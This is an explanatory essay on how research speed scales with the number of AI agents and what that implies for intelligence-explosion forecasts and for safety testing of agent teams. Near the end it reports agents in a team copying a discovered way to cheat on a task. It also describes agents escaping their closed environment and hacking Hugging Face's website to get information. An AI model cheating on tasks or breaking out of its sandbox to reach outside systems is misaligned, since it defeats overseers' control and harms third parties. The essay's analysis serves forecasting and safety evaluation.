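In October 2026, agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI gave them. If agents eventually do all of a laboratory's research, better AI would let the laboratory run more and better agents, which would improve AI further. Forecasters call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Its likelihood depends partly on how much faster research goes with, say, a thousand times as many agents.

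### From agents to progress

Economic models of automated research usually contain an equation like this one, from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of AI algorithms, so the left-hand side is the speed at which they improve. F combines computing power for experiments (K) and the work of human or AI researchers (L) into a single measure of research effort. θ is a constant. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much faster research goes when more of it happens at once.

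Suppose that the number of agents and the computing power both grow a thousandfold, so that research effort does too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1,000^λ:

| λ | Ten times the effort | A thousand times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 126 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 2,000 |

The equation assumes that λ is at most 1, which rules out superlinear gains. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why research might fall short even of linear gains. Two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles the number of goods made.

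The ARC-AGI-3 tests gave an exponent of 1.1 for solve rates, but its 95% interval is consistent with a thousandfold increase in agents producing anywhere from 63 to 63,000 times the progress. A solve rate is also the wrong kind of quantity to use for λ, because it has a maximum.

Agents may multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two-thirds in research effort and researchers the remaining third. With those weights and a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, a thousand times as many agents produce only ten times the effort. At λ = 0.7, research then goes 5 times as fast, instead of the 126 times it would reach if effort also grew a thousandfold.

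### When the loop feeds itself

Dividing both sides of the equation by A, and writing β for 1 − φ, gives the growth rate of A as θ × A^(−β) × F^λ. If better algorithms let a laboratory run proportionally more agents, and nothing else holds research back, F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. Forecasters express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for an explosion.

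Researchers can estimate r from past data without separating λ from β. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that limited computing power reduces r by about a factor of three, to below 1.

Those data come mostly from human researchers, though, and agents may have a different λ. Suppose human research has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2. If agents duplicate one another's work more than people do and have λ = 0.4, r falls to 0.8 and the explosion doesn't happen. Measuring λ for teams of agents is therefore useful even to a forecaster who trusts the historical estimate.

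### Where the values of λ come from

Many of the values in use are judgements. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about companies of different sizes, assumes the equivalent of 0.7 for growth from 800 employees to 4,000, and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Under these assumptions, the fivefold increase makes research 3.1 times as fast, and the next fiftyfold increase speeds it up by only a further factor of 3.2.

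Other forecasters have argued for a single exponent between about 0.4 and 0.7, but a single exponent is hard to defend over a wide range of team sizes. With an exponent of 0.4, a thousand researchers do as much as a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast. That sounds reasonable, but the same exponent implies that the thousand do only as much as one researcher who works 16 times as fast, which sounds far too low.

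*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and a 2025 forecast by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, as is agreement between copies of one model. The research supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, relies less on such estimates and starts from how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help.

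*Import AI 475* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Clark, summarises Toby Ord's estimate of λ from tests of agents. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so each used about half as many and, in theory, they could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower value because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

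This is better evidence than a thought experiment, and it falls within the range forecasters had assumed. However, the curves stop before a single agent fills its context window. Ord suspects that one agent's returns drop once it has to compact its context, at about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a team might then become competitive. But ten agents with 900,000 tokens of reasoning each would also have to exchange summaries, because no agent could hold all of the others' work. Ord thinks there may be a real effect but finds it "tricky to nail down".

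### Naam's case that agents add speed more than intelligence

Naam argued in October 2026 that parallel agents mainly help finish work sooner. On problems that are hard for one agent, Naam wrote, the gains from adding more agents "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. Without a breakthrough in how agents divide problems, Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

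The main evidence is Naam's comparison of curves from experiments with teams and curves from studies that predict an intelligence explosion. Naam scales each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, and extends it to 100 agents and then to a billion. The experimental curves are far lower at 100 agents and orders of magnitude lower at a billion.

Some of that gap could come from the tests. In a research model with λ = 0.7, a billion agents gain about 500,000 of these units. On a test where one agent scores 50% and ten score 75%, a billion agents could gain at most two units, because the score stops at 100%. The billion-agent comparison also requires a long extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues' largest comparison had 100 agents, and a billion is ten million times as many.

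Speed also matters more in this debate than the contrast with intelligence suggests, because the left-hand side of the growth equation is a speed. If a thousand agents do a year of ordinary AI research in a week, algorithms improve about 50 times as fast, even if no agent has an idea that a single agent working alone would never have had. Naam's argument is strongest if AI research depends on a few problems that today's agents can't solve at any speed. Naam says the harder question is whether teams can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement may need.

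Some evidence suggests that teams do more than save time. Teams of five usually won the grid game LP85, which no solo agent won even with five times the moves. But this is only one game, and winning it is very different from coming up with a new idea in machine learning.

In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated, partly from OpenAI's figures for tokens and experiments, that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam calls the estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

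Evidence that agents have become much better at working in parallel would change Naam's mind. The October essay lists measurements to track and makes predictions about a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had just released, which makes its argument easier to test than most in the debate. Noah Smith, whose blog published both essays, doubts that the answer matters much while single models keep improving so quickly.

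### A ceiling that can move

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the standard models for a different reason. Even with λ well below 1, their equation lets research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

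Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelisation technology, which covers everything that helps people or agents divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and Anthropic's software for agent teams. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelisation technology, then limits research effort.

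Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents and its tools can keep at most 10,000 usefully busy. If it expands to a million agents, research becomes 126 times as fast under the standard equation with λ = 0.7. With the 10,000-agent ceiling, it becomes only 5 times as fast, and the last 990,000 agents add nothing until the tools improve. Amdahl's law also caps the gain from extra agents, but Trammell's ceiling rises as technology advances.

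What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard forecast is unaffected.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

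Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. The data can still rule out an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than the effort put into them, but they can't establish that one will happen.

Two things keep AI research from being fully parallel. Some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and faster chips shorten that wait but extra chips don't. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results. Agents can coordinate in this way more easily than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and logs. Trammell expects this to raise the limit on parallel research a great deal, but only once.

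Copies also share biases, which is a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Further training could eventually make agents more varied than a human team. Agents could also become better researchers individually, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same.

Tests of teams so far give some support to the idea that the ceiling on the number of useful agents can rise. A single forum of 100 agents did worse than ten forums of ten, so organisation alone changed how many agents were useful. In Anthropic's 80-agent teams, newer models merged most of their code where older ones had failed. Neither result shows how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

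Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because research also slows as easy improvements run out, and a long project would mix that effect with the inefficiency of working in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise the limit on what adding agents can achieve.

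### Intelligence as something social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next large advance to come from societies of people and agents. They consider a single enormous mind unlikely and think forecasters are wrong to picture one. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence also came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it outside anyone's head. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they regulated.

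*Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) traces the idea to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as many simple processes that are intelligent only in combination.

Evans and colleagues also have experimental evidence from single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different perspectives. Strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy on hard problems. Models also came to use the style more, without being taught to, when training rewarded only correct answers.

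This finding supports a social view of intelligence, but it weakens the case for teams just as much. If one model can carry out a debate within its own reasoning, a single agent already gets much of the benefit of debating with others. That would help explain why agents that reread their own answers did about as well as agents that debated.

The essay contains no measurements of how results grow with team size, and human history can't supply them. Its discussion of organisation is more useful to forecasters. Social scientists have spent a century studying how hierarchy, roles and norms affect groups, and AI researchers have used almost none of this work. An exponent measured on a crudely organised team may therefore be a poor guide to how a well-organised one would scale.

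### Agents trained to work together

A related reply to Naam is that most tests used agents that had not been trained to cooperate, so the results may understate what trained teams could do. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that training will replace the hand-written roles of earlier systems, although it also attributes many of the gains from teams to extra tokens.

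Some trained systems now exist, and their results are good but sublinear. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to act as a lead agent that designs its own team. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, this raised the model's BrowseComp score from 60.6% to 78.4% and cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5. The team made 45% fewer errors than the single agent, but its score was only 1.29 times as high. That is an exponent of 0.37 if the team had two agents, and less if it had more. The score could not have doubled, however, because it started at 60.6% and the maximum is 100%.

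Doubleword built an open-source version of the system and used it to look for security flaws in a program of about 2.4 million tokens, too large for a million-token context window. It concludes that a team can beat one long-context agent on cost and output when the work is wide and easy to split.

*SearchSwarm* describes a much smaller model, trained to hand parts of a search to copies of itself and combine their summaries. It scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, the best result for a model of its size. This kind of training can also make a model better at searching alone, so comparing its score with those of other models doesn't show how much the delegation added.

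The Avalon model is the most informative case, because Zarov and colleagues trained it for teamwork and compared it with a single agent. On their search test, its exponent in tokens was at most 0.27. Training for cooperation is still new and may improve quickly, but so far it hasn't produced a measured superlinear gain on this kind of task.

### Testing teams for dangerous capabilities

Before a company releases a model, it may test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. If a single agent fails every time, the company may conclude that the model lacks the ability. The LP85 result suggests that this conclusion could be wrong, because testing only solo agents would have missed what teams could do.

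Giving a team and a single agent equal compute matters much less in safety tests than in forecasting. Forecasters want to know whether a team uses tokens better than one agent does, but an attacker only needs a team that succeeds at an affordable price, whether the gain came from communication or from spending five times as much.

A basic check can take only a few runs when the effect is large, but smaller effects require more. If teams of five succeed 65% of the time, five team runs would all fail only 0.5% of the time. If the true success rate is 8%, 20 team runs would all fail 19% of the time, and it takes 36 runs to bring that below 5%.

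Tests of how long a task an agent can finish have a similar weakness, since voting on each step can let agents finish longer tasks. But teams sometimes do much worse than one agent, so an evaluator measuring the most a model can do should test both a single agent and a team, and report the better result.

A test with five agents doesn't set a limit on what a thousand could do, and results for one model may not apply to the next. If the software for running teams improves after a model's release, the model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Evaluators would then have to repeat the team tests on models they had already cleared. Anthropic has begun to test teams, as in its 45-agent search for software flaws.

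Bad behaviour can also become more common in a team. Suppose a single agent has a 5% chance of finding a way to cheat on a task. If 32 agents work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 81%. If the others then copy whatever scores best, as they did in Bakker's fully visible teams, the expected share of agents that cheat rises from 5% to 81%. A test of one agent would therefore be a poor guide to the team's behaviour, even if it measured the 5% correctly.

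Ananthaswamy describes reports of a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment they were working in, reached the internet and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a problem. Clark cites the hack as a case of agents achieving more together than the sum of what each could achieve alone. That may be right, but the hack alone doesn't establish it, because there was no comparison with a single agent.

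Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will depend on the environment that agents share, and that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough. Evans and colleagues would put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for agents, with some agents auditing others.

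*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) considers agents that belong to different people and companies and deal directly with one another, for example to negotiate prices or shortlist job applications. Baronchelli calls whether a single model behaves well "the wrong size" of question for this setting. No developer can test such a population alone, because some of the agents run on its competitors' models.
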